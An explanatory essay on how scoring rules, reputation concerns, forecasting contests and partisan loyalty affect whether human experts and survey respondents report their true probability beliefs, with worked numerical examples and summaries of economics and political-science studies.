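# Eliciting honest probability estimates from agents with other incentives

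## Beliefs, reports and the incentives that separate them

Probability elicitation is the practice of asking someone with relevant knowledge to state, as a number, how likely an uncertain event is. A patient might ask a doctor for the chance of recovery, or an oil company might ask a geologist for the chance of oil under a field. Statisticians, economists and meteorologists have studied the practice since the mid-twentieth century, and much of their work concerns incentives. The person giving the number often cares about something besides its accuracy, such as keeping a job, pleasing colleagues or influencing the decision that will follow. Any of these motives can lead the person to state a probability different from the one they believe.

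The principal is whoever asks for the probability, and may pay for it or act on it. The agent is the person, organisation or system that answers. The agent's belief, p, is the probability it holds, and its report, r, is the probability it states. A non-epistemic incentive is any benefit from a report that does not depend on the report's accuracy.

A belief in this sense need not be accurate. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods in economics, covers only how an experimenter can learn what a subject thinks. Beliefs are not always precise, either. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that people find it hard to elicit even their own probabilities, because those probabilities are vague, in a passage that Sono (2006) reproduces in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Treating p as a single definite number is a useful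 simplification.

For example, an adviser to a company's board might believe that a proposed project has a 60% chance of success, so p = 0.6. The board sees only the adviser's reported probability, r, and would like some reason to think that r equals p.

### Paying for accuracy

The board could wait until the project succeeds or fails and then pay the adviser according to how good the report was. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a payment. Under the most obvious rule, which is linear, the payment is proportional to the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome. With a maximum payment of 100, a report of 0.6 earns 60 if the project succeeds and 40 if it fails.

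This gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate. Her expected payment from a report r is 100(0.6r + 0.4(1 − r)), which simplifies to 40 + 20r. This increases with r, so she does best by claiming to be certain and reporting 1. If she believed the probability was below 0.5, she would do best by reporting 0, and at exactly 0.5 every report would give her the same expected payment. The linear score also rewards exaggeration when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain expects a score of 0.54 from reporting those probabilities and 0.7 from reporting that sun is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject the version of the linear score for continuous quantities for the same reason, "despite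 its intuitive appeal".

Squaring the error cures the problem. The quadratic payment is k(1 − (x − r)²), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and k sets the size of the payment. An agent with belief p expects to receive

k[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = k[1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²].

The report appears only in the last term. A square cannot be negative, so the agent does best by reporting r = p, which makes that term zero. Any other report loses the agent k(p − r)² in expectation. With k = 100, the adviser's sums are as follows.

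| Report | Quadratic payment if the project succeeds | Quadratic payment if it fails | Expected quadratic payment | Expected linear payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 64 | 76 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 36 | 72 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Schlag and colleagues describe the quadratic rule as a series of purchases. As the adviser raises her report from zero, she buys small claims that pay out if the event happens, at a price that climbs steadily from 0 to 1. Each claim is worth p to her, so she keeps buying until the price reaches p, and that price is her report. Under the linear rule the price is constant, so if the first claim is worth buying, every later one is too, and she buys them all.

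The argument assumes an agent who cares only about the expected payment. A risk-averse agent might prefer to report 0.5, which guarantees a payment of 75 and lowers the expected payment by only one unit. Real subjects depart from the theory in this and other ways.

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, whatever the agent believes, reporting that belief gives a higher expected payment than any other report. Under a rule that is merely proper, no other report does better, but some may do equally well. A flat fee is merely proper because it pays the same for every report.

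The quadratic payment is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. With k = 100, an honest agent's expected payment plotted against p is a bowl-shaped curve that has its minimum of 75 at p = 0.5 and rises to 100 at p = 0 and p = 1. A fixed report r pays one sum on success and another on failure, so its expected payment is a straight line in p. That line touches the curve at p = r and lies below it everywhere else. The gap between them at the agent's actual belief is the expected cost of misreporting. Conversely, the tangent lines of any smooth bowl-shaped curve with no straight stretches define a strictly proper rule. A different curve gives the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A false claim of certainty costs the adviser 16 units in expectation under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule the expected cost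 is infinite, because she thinks failure is possible but has given it zero probability.

Three people did most to establish these ideas. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and remarked that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be fooling nobody but himself. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy treated the matter as a problem about contracts. He asked how to pay a weatherman so that he would state his actual probabilities and also do the investigating his client would want, as he recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy 1981). Savage's 1971 paper worked out the general theory, including the correspondence between rules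 and convex curves (the bowls).

### When the report brings something else

So far the adviser has gained nothing from her report except the payment. The general case adds a second term:

total payoff = payment for accuracy + outside benefit from the report.

With the quadratic payment, the agent's total payoff is k(1 − (x − r)²) + B(r), where B(r) is whatever the report brings the agent besides this payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses a sum of this form. There, the second term comes from the decision the principal makes in response to the report, and it may also vary with the outcome.

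The outside benefit can come from reputation. In another passage in Sono, Savage separated an expert's incentive "to appear worthy" of being kept on and promoted from the incentive to be worthy, and thought that this gap complicated every use of scoring rules with professionals. The benefit can also come from belonging to a group. A party volunteer who tells friends that their candidate will probably lose may find them less friendly afterwards, whoever wins. Finally, it can come from a stake in the decision. In Boutilier's example, someone in one division of a company misstates the likely demand for a product to draw research money to that division.

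Even a small outside incentive can lead an adviser to misreport her belief. Suppose the board likes optimists, and each extra percentage point in the report earns her 0.2 units of goodwill, so that B(r) = 20r. With k = 100, her expected total is 76 − 100(0.6 − r)² + 20r, which is highest at r = 0.7. Overstating the chance of success by ten points lowers her expected payment by one unit but earns her two units of goodwill. If the outside benefit rises at a constant rate b, her best report is p + b/(2k), up to the limit of 1. Doubling the payment for accuracy halves the exaggeration to five points, but no finite payment removes it. This is because the expected loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, so with k = 100 the first point lowers her expected payment by only 0.01 units, while earning her 0.2 units of goodwill. A strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal only when the rest of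 the agent's payoff does not depend on the report. For other cases, economists have designed extra payments that offset a known stake.

If the board pays nothing for accuracy, the adviser's payoff is just B(r), so her best report is 1 whatever she believes.

### Four explanations for one number

Suppose the evidence on the project supports a probability of 0.6, but the board hears 0.8. The adviser may be lying, but there are at least three other explanations, and the board can't tell which is correct from the number alone. Payment for honesty directly addresses only lying, because the proof that r = p is the best report takes p as given. The proof doesn't cover how the agent arrived at p or whether the agent knows how to express it.

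In the case already described, the adviser misreports deliberately. She believes 0.6 but writes 0.8 because approval of the project would enlarge her department. She can work out that this lowers her expected payment under the quadratic rule by 4 units. If her department's growth is worth less to her than that, she will write 0.6 instead.

A motivated belief is one that the agent holds sincerely but would not have reached without wanting it to be true. Suppose the adviser has spent two years on the project and has come to regard each setback as a one-off. She believes 0.8 and reports 0.8. By her estimate, that report earns an expected 84 units, and reporting 0.6 would lower her expected score by 4. If the chance of success really is 0.6, she will average 72 units over many such projects, while a colleague who believes and reports 0.6 would average 76. Neyman points out that a single quantity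 measures both the expected loss from lying about a belief and the expected loss from honestly holding a wrong one. The adviser therefore loses the same 4 units as someone who believes 0.6 but reports 0.8, but she does not expect the loss and has no reason to change her answer. The board cannot tell the two apart from their scores.

Lack of effort produces an honest report of a poorly informed belief. Suppose the adviser has not opened the file. She remembers that about four in five of the company's projects succeed and says 0.8, when an afternoon's reading would have brought her down to 0.6. A scoring rule can encourage her to read, but how much it does so depends on the size of the payment. Say she expects the reading to leave her either certain of success or at 0.6, with equal chances. With k = 100, her expected payment is 84 if she stays at 0.8, and the average of 100 and 76, which is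 88, if she reads first. Reading therefore raises her expected payment by 4 units. With k = 10 it adds only 0.4, and she may well skip it, even though the smaller payment is still enough to make her report whatever she believes, provided she has no outside benefit to weigh against it. Savage, in the text that Sono quotes, saw that a principal might want large sums at stake to encourage effort, but worried that they would also bring out people's attitudes to risk and distort their answers. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments, on top of an ordinary fee, would be enough.

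Confusion about probabilities is a different problem, because the reported number does not mean what the principal thinks it means. The adviser may think the odds on success are three to two, a probability of 0.6, but write 80 because she took the question to be asking for a mark out of a hundred for the proposal's quality. A similar misreading may explain why people asked for a range that is very likely to contain some quantity tend to give one that is far too narrow. Psychologists have usually attributed this to overconfidence, but these people may instead be answering a different question. Schlag and colleagues mention experiments suggesting that people regard a range with about a 50% chance of being right as the proper balance between being correct and being informative, even when the question calls for much more certainty. A larger payment does little for someone who has misread the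 question, but a clearer question might help, as might practice with feedback. Savage reported a general feeling among people who had tried scoring rules on themselves that frequent use helped them find their own probabilities faster and more accurately, though he thought this would be difficult to test.

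## How concern for reputation and rank distorts forecasts

Wanting to be known for accuracy does not always make a forecaster honest. Keane and Runkle argued in 1998 that analysts' published forecasts show what they really expect, because their livelihoods depend on their accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, quote this argument and show where it fails. A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome, but a client deciding whether to rehire a forecaster wants to know how good her private information is. Her forecast mixes that information with what everyone already knew, so the client tries to separate the two. The forecaster can often make her information look better by reporting something other than her belief.

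### Hiding an unwelcome result

Suppose a company's board thinks a project has an 80% chance of success. Its adviser runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the result is negative. Of 100 projects like this one, 80 would succeed, and 24 of those would wrongly test negative. The other 20 would fail, and 14 of those would test negative. Successful projects therefore account for 24 of the 38 negative results, so the adviser now believes the chance of success is 63%. After a positive result, she would have believed it was 90%. If the board assumes she is honest, it can tell which result she got from the probability she reports.

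Once the project has succeeded or failed, the board will ask whether her test was right. Even after a negative result, she thinks the project has a 63% chance of success, so she expects that result to look wrong more often than right. If she reports 90%, the board will think the result was positive, which she expects to look right 63% of the time.

Suppose half of all advisers have tests that are right 90% of the time, the other half have tests that are right 50% of the time, and neither the adviser nor the board knows which kind she is. If her test result looks right, the board's probability that she is a good adviser rises from 50% to 64%. If it looks wrong, that probability falls to 17%. On average, it will be 34% if she reports her honest estimate of 63%, and 47% if she reports 90%. Under the quadratic payment with k = 100, the same exaggeration would have lowered her expected payment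 by about 7 units.

In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, with two possible outcomes and two possible signals, an adviser concerned about her reputation no longer does best by reporting honestly once the public probability is more extreme than her signal's accuracy. For a test that is right 70% of the time, that means a public probability above 70% or below 30%. Between those limits, she believes the outcome her test indicates is the more likely one, so she does best by revealing the result.

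A board that understands this will ignore a report of 90% and keep its estimate at 80%, whatever the test found. If the project is worth approving only when its chance of success is above 75%, the board will approve projects it would have rejected after an honest report of 63%.

### Shading towards the consensus

Most economic forecasts concern quantities. Suppose the public estimate is that the economy will grow by 2% next year, but an economist's own research points to 4%. If the two are equally precise, her best forecast is halfway between them, at 3%. A client who assumes she is honest can work backward from 3% to infer that her research pointed to 4%, and he will later judge her research by how close 4% was to actual growth.

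But she expects the actual figure to be about 3%, so she would like him to think that her research pointed to 3%. To give him that impression, she would have to report 2.5%. If the public estimate and her research each have a standard error of one percentage point, reporting 2.5% instead of 3% raises the expected squared error of her forecast from 0.5 to 0.75. It also makes her look better informed, because it lowers the expected squared error of the signal that the client attributes to her from 1.5 to 0.5.

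The client might learn to expect this and take 2.5% to mean a signal of 4%. But then she would report 2.25%, which he would take to mean a signal of 3%. Any rule that lets him recover her exact signal gives her a reason to report a different number. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium fully reveals the signal, where an equilibrium is a situation in which each side responds as well as it can to the other. They call this reputational cheap talk, because her report affects her only through what the client concludes about her.

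In one equilibrium, the forecaster says only "high" or "low". The client can believe her about the direction but not the size, because if her research points to 4%, she does expect growth above 2% and wants credit for predicting it. She says "high" whether her research points to 2.1% or to 6%. With the standard errors above, the client's best estimate is 2.56% after "high" and 1.44% after "low". These estimates are unbiased, but they contain much less information than an honest forecast would. In another equilibrium, which always exists in this kind of game, the forecaster's words mean nothing and the client ignores them.

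The forecaster will report honestly if the client commits in advance to judging her by the size of her forecast error. A contract based on a strictly proper scoring rule is one such commitment. Without a contract, the client has no reason to keep his commitment, because once he knows the growth figure, he can learn more about her ability by inferring her signal. The problem also disappears if there is no public information or if her private information is perfect, but neither is common.

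The argument assumes that the forecaster knows no more about her own ability than the client does. If she knows she is good, she has a reason to exaggerate, since well-informed people tend to move further from the consensus. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) discusses the economist Owen Lamont's finding that older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. This incentive to exaggerate might explain his finding, since those forecasters had presumably had longer to form a view of their own talent.

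Economists had already connected reputation with conformity. In a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein, which Marinovic and colleagues summarise, two managers make investment decisions one after the other, and each wants to look well informed. Well-informed managers tend to receive similar signals, so the second manager risks looking uninformed if he disagrees with the first. He therefore copies the first manager and ignores his own information, which is called herding. In the later theory, a forecaster moves towards what the public already believes even if no colleague has spoken before her.

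### An experiment with coloured balls

These ideas are hard to test on professional forecasters because researchers rarely know what a forecaster privately believed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by creating the private information themselves. Just over 90 people took part in their main experiment, some as reporters and the rest as evaluators. In each round, a computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The reporter saw the shell, and the core represented the outcome. In half the rounds, on average, the ball came from an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched. In the other rounds, it came from an urn in which the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

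The reporter told the evaluator the colour of the shell. The evaluator then saw the core and stated a probability that the urn was informative. The higher this probability, the more the reporter earned. The evaluator was paid separately for accuracy.

Balls with blue cores made up 60% of the total in some rounds and 80% in others. Reporters could lie only after seeing an orange shell. When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core, so a reporter with a trusting evaluator did best by telling the truth. When 80% were blue, above the dividing line of 75%, the core was still more likely to be blue (57%) after an orange shell, and the reporter did better by lying, whatever the evaluator believed.

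Once they had experience of the game, reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time in the 60% condition and 37% in the 80% condition. The theory implies a difference in this direction, but the difference was modest, and reporters often lied even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. About 41% of reporters lied most of the time in both conditions, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched between truth and lies as the theory would suggest.

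Evaluators judged wrong reports of "blue" too harshly in the 80% condition. Reporters lied more in that condition than in the 60% condition, so a wrong report of "blue" should have counted less against them. Given how often reporters lied, evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn at 44% after such a report, but their average answer was 30%. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators confused accuracy with honesty. Reports of "blue" were right 82% of the time in the 80% condition and 66% of the time in the 60% condition, largely because the 80% condition had more blue cores.

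In another version, 47 new reporters were evaluated by a computer programmed to treat every report as truthful. Truth-telling rose to about two-thirds in the 60% condition and changed little in the 80% condition. When the computer instead started with an uncertain estimate of reporters' honesty and updated it from experience, people behaved as they had with human evaluators. So a trusting audience seems to encourage honesty, provided the outcome is uncertain enough. Meloso and colleagues conclude that firms should trust experts most on questions the firms know least about.

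### Saying "I don't know"

When no expert could be expected to find the answer to a question, the honest response is to admit this, which in a forecast means reporting the probability everyone started with. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, repeat a story in which interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey complained that Daryl Morey was not certain enough in his opinions, and he replied that this was because he wasn't certain.

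Their model has competent and incompetent experts, and answerable and unanswerable questions. A competent expert finds the answer to an answerable question and can tell when a question is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns nothing. Suppose half of experts are competent, a quarter of questions are answerable, and every expert without an answer says "I don't know." A client who hears this will put the chance that the expert is competent at 43%.

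Now suppose the client checks answers against what happens. An expert who guesses correctly will seem competent. Backus and Little argue that the client can't credibly threaten to treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A competent expert facing an unanswerable question knows no more about the answer than an incompetent one, and has just as much reason to guess. After a wrong guess, the client should therefore still put the chance that the expert is competent at 43%. Since guessing can improve an expert's reputation without putting it at risk, no expert admits ignorance.

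Experts have more reason to admit ignorance if the client can find out afterwards whether the question was answerable. If a competent expert answers an unanswerable question, the client will take him for a fraud. If he admits that he doesn't know, the client will put his chance of being competent at 50%, because every expert would have had to say the same. An incompetent expert can't tell which sort of question he has. If he guesses, there is a 25% chance that the question was answerable and he will pass for competent, so his expected reputation is 25%. If he admits ignorance, there is a 75% chance that the question was unanswerable and the client will put him at 50%, which gives him 37.5% on average, so he admits it too. With these numbers, he would go back to guessing if more than a third of questions were answerable, but a competent expert would still be honest.

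Backus and Little therefore recommend checking whether the data could ever have settled the question, as well as or instead of checking the prediction. Other experts could do this, and Backus and Little suggest that firms might do well to have experts managed by other experts. Sometimes events show that a question was unanswerable, as when an election turns out to be so close that nobody should have claimed to know the winner. But a client often hires an expert precisely because he can't judge such things himself.

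### Competing for a single prize

Some forecasters are scored by a fixed rule, but only the one with the highest score wins anything. This brings back the incentive to misreport, because expected score no longer matters to them, only the chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening and knows that her only rival will report 60%. If she also reports 60%, they tie and she wins half the time. If she reports 61%, her expected score falls very slightly, but she beats him whenever the event happens, which by her estimate is 60% of the time.

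A contest can even leave the best forecaster with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice correctly reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses. She can raise her chance of winning to 50% by reporting either 0% or 100%.

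Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In an interview quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), he explained that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

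Forecasters also gain by exaggerating when there are very many contestants. If the economist's research points to 4% growth, the public expects 2%, and the two sources are equally precise, an honest forecast of 3% gives her the best chance of being exactly right. But most of her rivals are closer to 2%, so going slightly above 3% hardly changes her chance of being right and reduces the number of people she would share the prize with. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives too much weight to their own information. In this equilibrium, she puts a weight of 0.62 on her research instead of 0.5 and forecasts 3.24%.

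Concern for reputation therefore pulls forecasts towards the consensus, while contests push them away. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two in a formula where a forecaster gives some weight to her reputation and the rest to winning. Applied to the economist, with standard errors of one percentage point, the formula gives these results.

| Weight on reputation | Weight she gives her own research | Her forecast |
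|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 3.24% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.73% |
| 0.43 | 0.21 | 2.41% |

The forecaster reports honestly only if the weight on reputation is exactly 0.20. At any other weight, she shades or exaggerates her forecast. The weight that produces honesty depends on how precise the public and private information are, so an organiser would need luck to choose it correctly.

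For every row in the table, a client who knew the forecaster's motives could use the forecast to work out what her research showed, and so recover her honest estimate of 3%. Once the weight on reputation reaches one half, the client can no longer do this, because the forecast stops depending on her research.

Exaggeration can even help a client who takes a simple average of many forecasts. If growth will be 4%, the economists' separate research findings will average about 4%. Each honest economist moves only halfway from 2% towards her own finding, so the average honest forecast is about 3%, however many economists there are. With contest incentives the average is about 3.24%, which is closer to 4%. Witkowski and colleagues point out, though, that better methods of combining forecasts already correct for this shortfall and can make good use of honest reports.

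### Estimating forecasters' motives

A narrow spread of forecasts is poor evidence of herding, since honest forecasters with weak private information will also stay close together. A better test is whether a forecast's distance above or below the consensus predicts its error, which it should not do if forecasters are honest. If forecasts above the consensus tend to turn out too high, and those below it too low, forecasters are exaggerating. The opposite pattern, in which high forecasts tend to turn out too low and low ones too high, shows that they are shading towards the consensus.

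Marinovic and colleagues applied this idea to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that the magazine *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. They estimated how precise the forecasters' private information was, and how much weight the forecasters gave it, from the variation in growth, the variation in forecasts and the relation between the two. An honest forecaster would have given it a weight of 0.13, but the forecasters gave it about 0.27, twice as much. The estimated weight on reputation was 0.005, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

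This suggests that the forecasters cared more about standing out than about appearing sound, but the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts implies. The forecasts covered only 33 years, and everyone forecasting in a given year was predicting the same outcome. The calculation treats the observations as independent, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. It also allows for only two motives. A forecaster who sincerely overestimated the quality of her own research would give it too much weight without wanting to win anything, and Marinovic and colleagues accept that their data fit this explanation too.

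Evidence on whether stock analysts herd is mixed. Two studies from 2006 found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus when they forecast earnings. A 2010 study of their recommendations to buy or sell found signs of herding. Other work suggests that less experienced analysts herd more, perhaps because they still have a reputation to earn.

### Making contests honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy if reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, so many small changes to a report do not affect who wins. Their solution is to add a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize.

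With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning can be set at one half plus half the difference between her quadratic score and her rival's, with scores running from 0 to 1. Her chance of winning then rises linearly with her expected score, so she does best by reporting her belief. Under this rule, if the forecaster in the earlier example believes 60% and has a rival at 60%, reporting 61% lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%, and claiming certainty lowers it to 42%. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would not work, because that total depends on what happens, and forecasters would gain by leaning towards the less likely outcome.

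But luck plays a large part in who wins. If one forecaster reports the true probability of 60%, a rival who reports 50% still wins 49.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honesty can do better at picking the more accurate of two forecasters from a single event. When there are many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly as long as they regard the events as unrelated.

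The lottery may need many events to find a good forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues point out that with 100 forecasters, the original guarantee required about a million events to find one whose accuracy was within 0.1 of the best. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants but the equivalent of only 2,278 events. Frongillo's team proved that the lottery needs far fewer events than the guarantee suggested, but the number still grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

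They then proposed a method from online learning, a branch of computer science that deals with choosing among advisers as evidence arrives. The organiser adds up each forecaster's scores over all the events and draws the winner at random, giving higher totals better chances. The formula for these chances is smooth, so no single event can change them by much. Over such small changes, a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost in proportion to her score, so she does worse by reporting a probability far from her belief, whatever the others do. Reports are approximately rather than exactly honest, but doubling the number of forecasters adds only a fixed number of events to those the organiser needs. An organiser who knew everyone's true beliefs could reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor.

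Most contests still give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking many questions does not always prevent this rule from distorting forecasts. Organisers have often assumed that it does, because luck evens out and the most accurate forecaster wins. The paper's counterexample has one forecaster who is much better than the rest.

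Suppose a forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. The rivals are certain to score 0.75 per event. If she reports honestly, she wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out the less likely way. If she reports 30% and 70% instead, she wins as long as fewer than 40% do. Moving her reports towards 50% lowers her expected score but raises her chance of winning. This remains her better strategy however many events there are.

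With 100 events, though, the benefit becomes very small. She expects about 10 upsets, and an honest report loses only if there are more than 30, which will almost never happen. Even a modest payment for accuracy would probably be enough to keep her honest. The contest itself doesn't pay her for accuracy, so an organiser who takes her reports literally could be wrong by 20 percentage points on every question.

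Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two rival forecasters will be roughly honest on every question. Each must be quite unsure what the other will report, the scores must be uncertain enough, and neither can expect to finish far ahead. A forecaster then can't tell whether she needs to take risks or protect a lead, so she does best by trying for a high score. Adding questions can undermine these conditions, because both forecasters know that the better one will build a large lead over a long contest.

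## Answers given out of loyalty or to fit in

Forecasters who want a reputation for skill care about the outcome because clients will judge their forecasts against it. The outcome matters much less to a party volunteer whose friends want to hear that their candidate will win, because they reward her for saying so whether or not he wins.

In political science, expressive responding means stating a belief you don't hold in order to show loyalty to a group or avoid its disapproval. Malka and Adelman (2022) stress in *Expressive Survey Responding* that such an answer must be insincere as well as expressive. A campaign volunteer who has convinced herself that her candidate will win is honestly reporting a motivated belief, so her answer doesn't qualify.

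Most of the evidence comes from American surveys, in which supporters of the two main parties often disagree about facts. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) give an example from 1988 in *You Cannot be Serious*. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% over the previous eight years, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. Over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may not have known about the fall, or they may not have wanted to give Reagan credit for it.

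### Paying for correct answers

When a survey pays for correct answers, respondents who give a loyal answer they think is less likely to be true earn less on average. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 60% chance that unemployment fell and a 30% chance that it rose, and that saying it rose gives her as much pleasure as receiving 20 cents. Without payment, she says it rose. If a correct answer earns $1, saying "fell" is worth 60 cents to her on average and saying "rose" is worth 50, including the pleasure, so she says it fell. But if she thought there was a 45% chance that it fell and a 35% chance that it rose, she would still say "rose", which would be worth 55 cents against 45. Payment should therefore have more effect on people who know something about the subject than on people who are guessing. Payment also reveals only which answer she thinks is most likely. To learn how likely she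 thinks it is, the survey would need a strictly proper scoring rule.

Prior's team ran experiments in 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president. They asked nationally representative samples of 618 and 1,511 people for five economic facts, such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Some respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004, or $2 in 2008. Others in 2008 received no money but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it harder to look up the answers. The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that suited the respondent's party, minus the percentage wrong in the other direction.

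Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, measured the gap between the average Republican and the average Democratic answer, as a percentage of the answer scale. In their first experiment, correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, some respondents earned money only for correct answers, and others also earned it for saying "don't know".

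| Experiment | Encouragement | Bias or gap without it | Bias or gap with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | $1 per correct answer | 12.9 | 8.1 | 37% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Appeal for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 | 66% |
| Bullock and colleagues, first | Entries in a prize draw | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
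| Bullock and colleagues, second | Money for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Bullock and colleagues, second | Money for correct answers and "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 | 81% |

The shares in the last column are rough. In Prior's two experiments combined, payment reduced the bias by 5.4 points, from 11.5 to 6.1, but the standard error was 2.6, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about ten points. The appeal worked as well as payment for Prior's team, but a similar appeal had no significant effect in Bullock's first experiment.

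Prior's team found that most of the improvement came from people who knew a lot about politics, as the example of the Democrat would suggest. Payment and the appeal made no difference to people who knew little. Naming Bush in the questions seemed to halve the effect, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

Paying for "don't know" lets people admit ignorance without giving up all the money. If a correct answer earned 10 cents and "don't know" earned 3, anyone who thought her best guess had less than a 30% chance of being right would earn more on average by saying "don't know". In Bullock's second experiment, respondents offered this option chose "don't know" nearly half the time, and the gap fell from 5.8% of the scale to 2.8%.

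But Bullock's team counted each "don't know" as an answer at the average of the scale, where it adds nothing to the gap. If half the respondents had said "don't know" at random and the rest had disagreed as much as before, the gap would have fallen to 2.9%. The result is good evidence that many partisans knew they were guessing, but it gives little reason to think the others became more honest. A guess can also be honest. Malka and Adelman point out that someone with no idea of the figures might sincerely guess that things had gone badly under a president she distrusted.

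### Honesty, effort or guessing the answer key

Bullock's team called this behaviour "partisan cheerleading". On this reading, people misstate their beliefs until doing so costs them money, and payment reveals what they already believed.

Payment might also change what respondents believe. A Democrat asked about unemployment might think only that Republicans run the economy badly. With a dollar at stake, she might also remember that several friends have recently found work. Both answers are sincere, but she has put more thought into the second. Political scientists call the quick, partisan answer congenial inference. Alternatively, paid respondents might give whatever answer they expect the researcher to count as correct.

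The 2008 appeal for accuracy removed about two-thirds of the partisan bias, but the share of correct answers rose only from 33.2% to 33.5%. Errors that favored the respondent's party fell by 3.4 points, and errors in the other direction rose by 3.2. If respondents had been hiding facts they knew, more of them should have given the right answer. Many seem instead to have replaced a partisan guess with a different guess. Payment raised the share of correct answers by about 4 points in Prior's experiments, but Bullock's team found no increase in theirs.

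A cleaner test of lying uses a question that hardly anyone could get wrong by mistake. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's plainly was, though Trump had claimed otherwise. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of non-voters. Answering required no memory and almost no reasoning, so lying is the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern with a smaller effect. Some partisans therefore lie in surveys, although 85% of Trump voters in the original study did not lie about the photographs.

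Peterson and Iyengar looked for signs that payment increased effort by letting respondents choose which information to consult before answering. Payment reduced partisan gaps by about a third without changing the sources people chose. This counts against the idea that payment makes people look for evidence more fairly, but paid respondents may still have thought harder about what they read.

Rumours carry the greatest risk that respondents will give the answer they think the researcher will mark correct. If a man believes that Obama is a Muslim and knows that the researcher doesn't, payment for a "correct" answer rewards him for denying his belief. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, Berinsky (2017) studied Republicans' belief in that rumour and Democrats' belief in the rumour that the federal government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. He tried several ways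 of encouraging sincerity without paying for correct answers. According to Malka and Adelman, none changed the proportion of people who endorsed the rumours. Either most of these people meant what they said, or the encouragement was too weak to change their answers.

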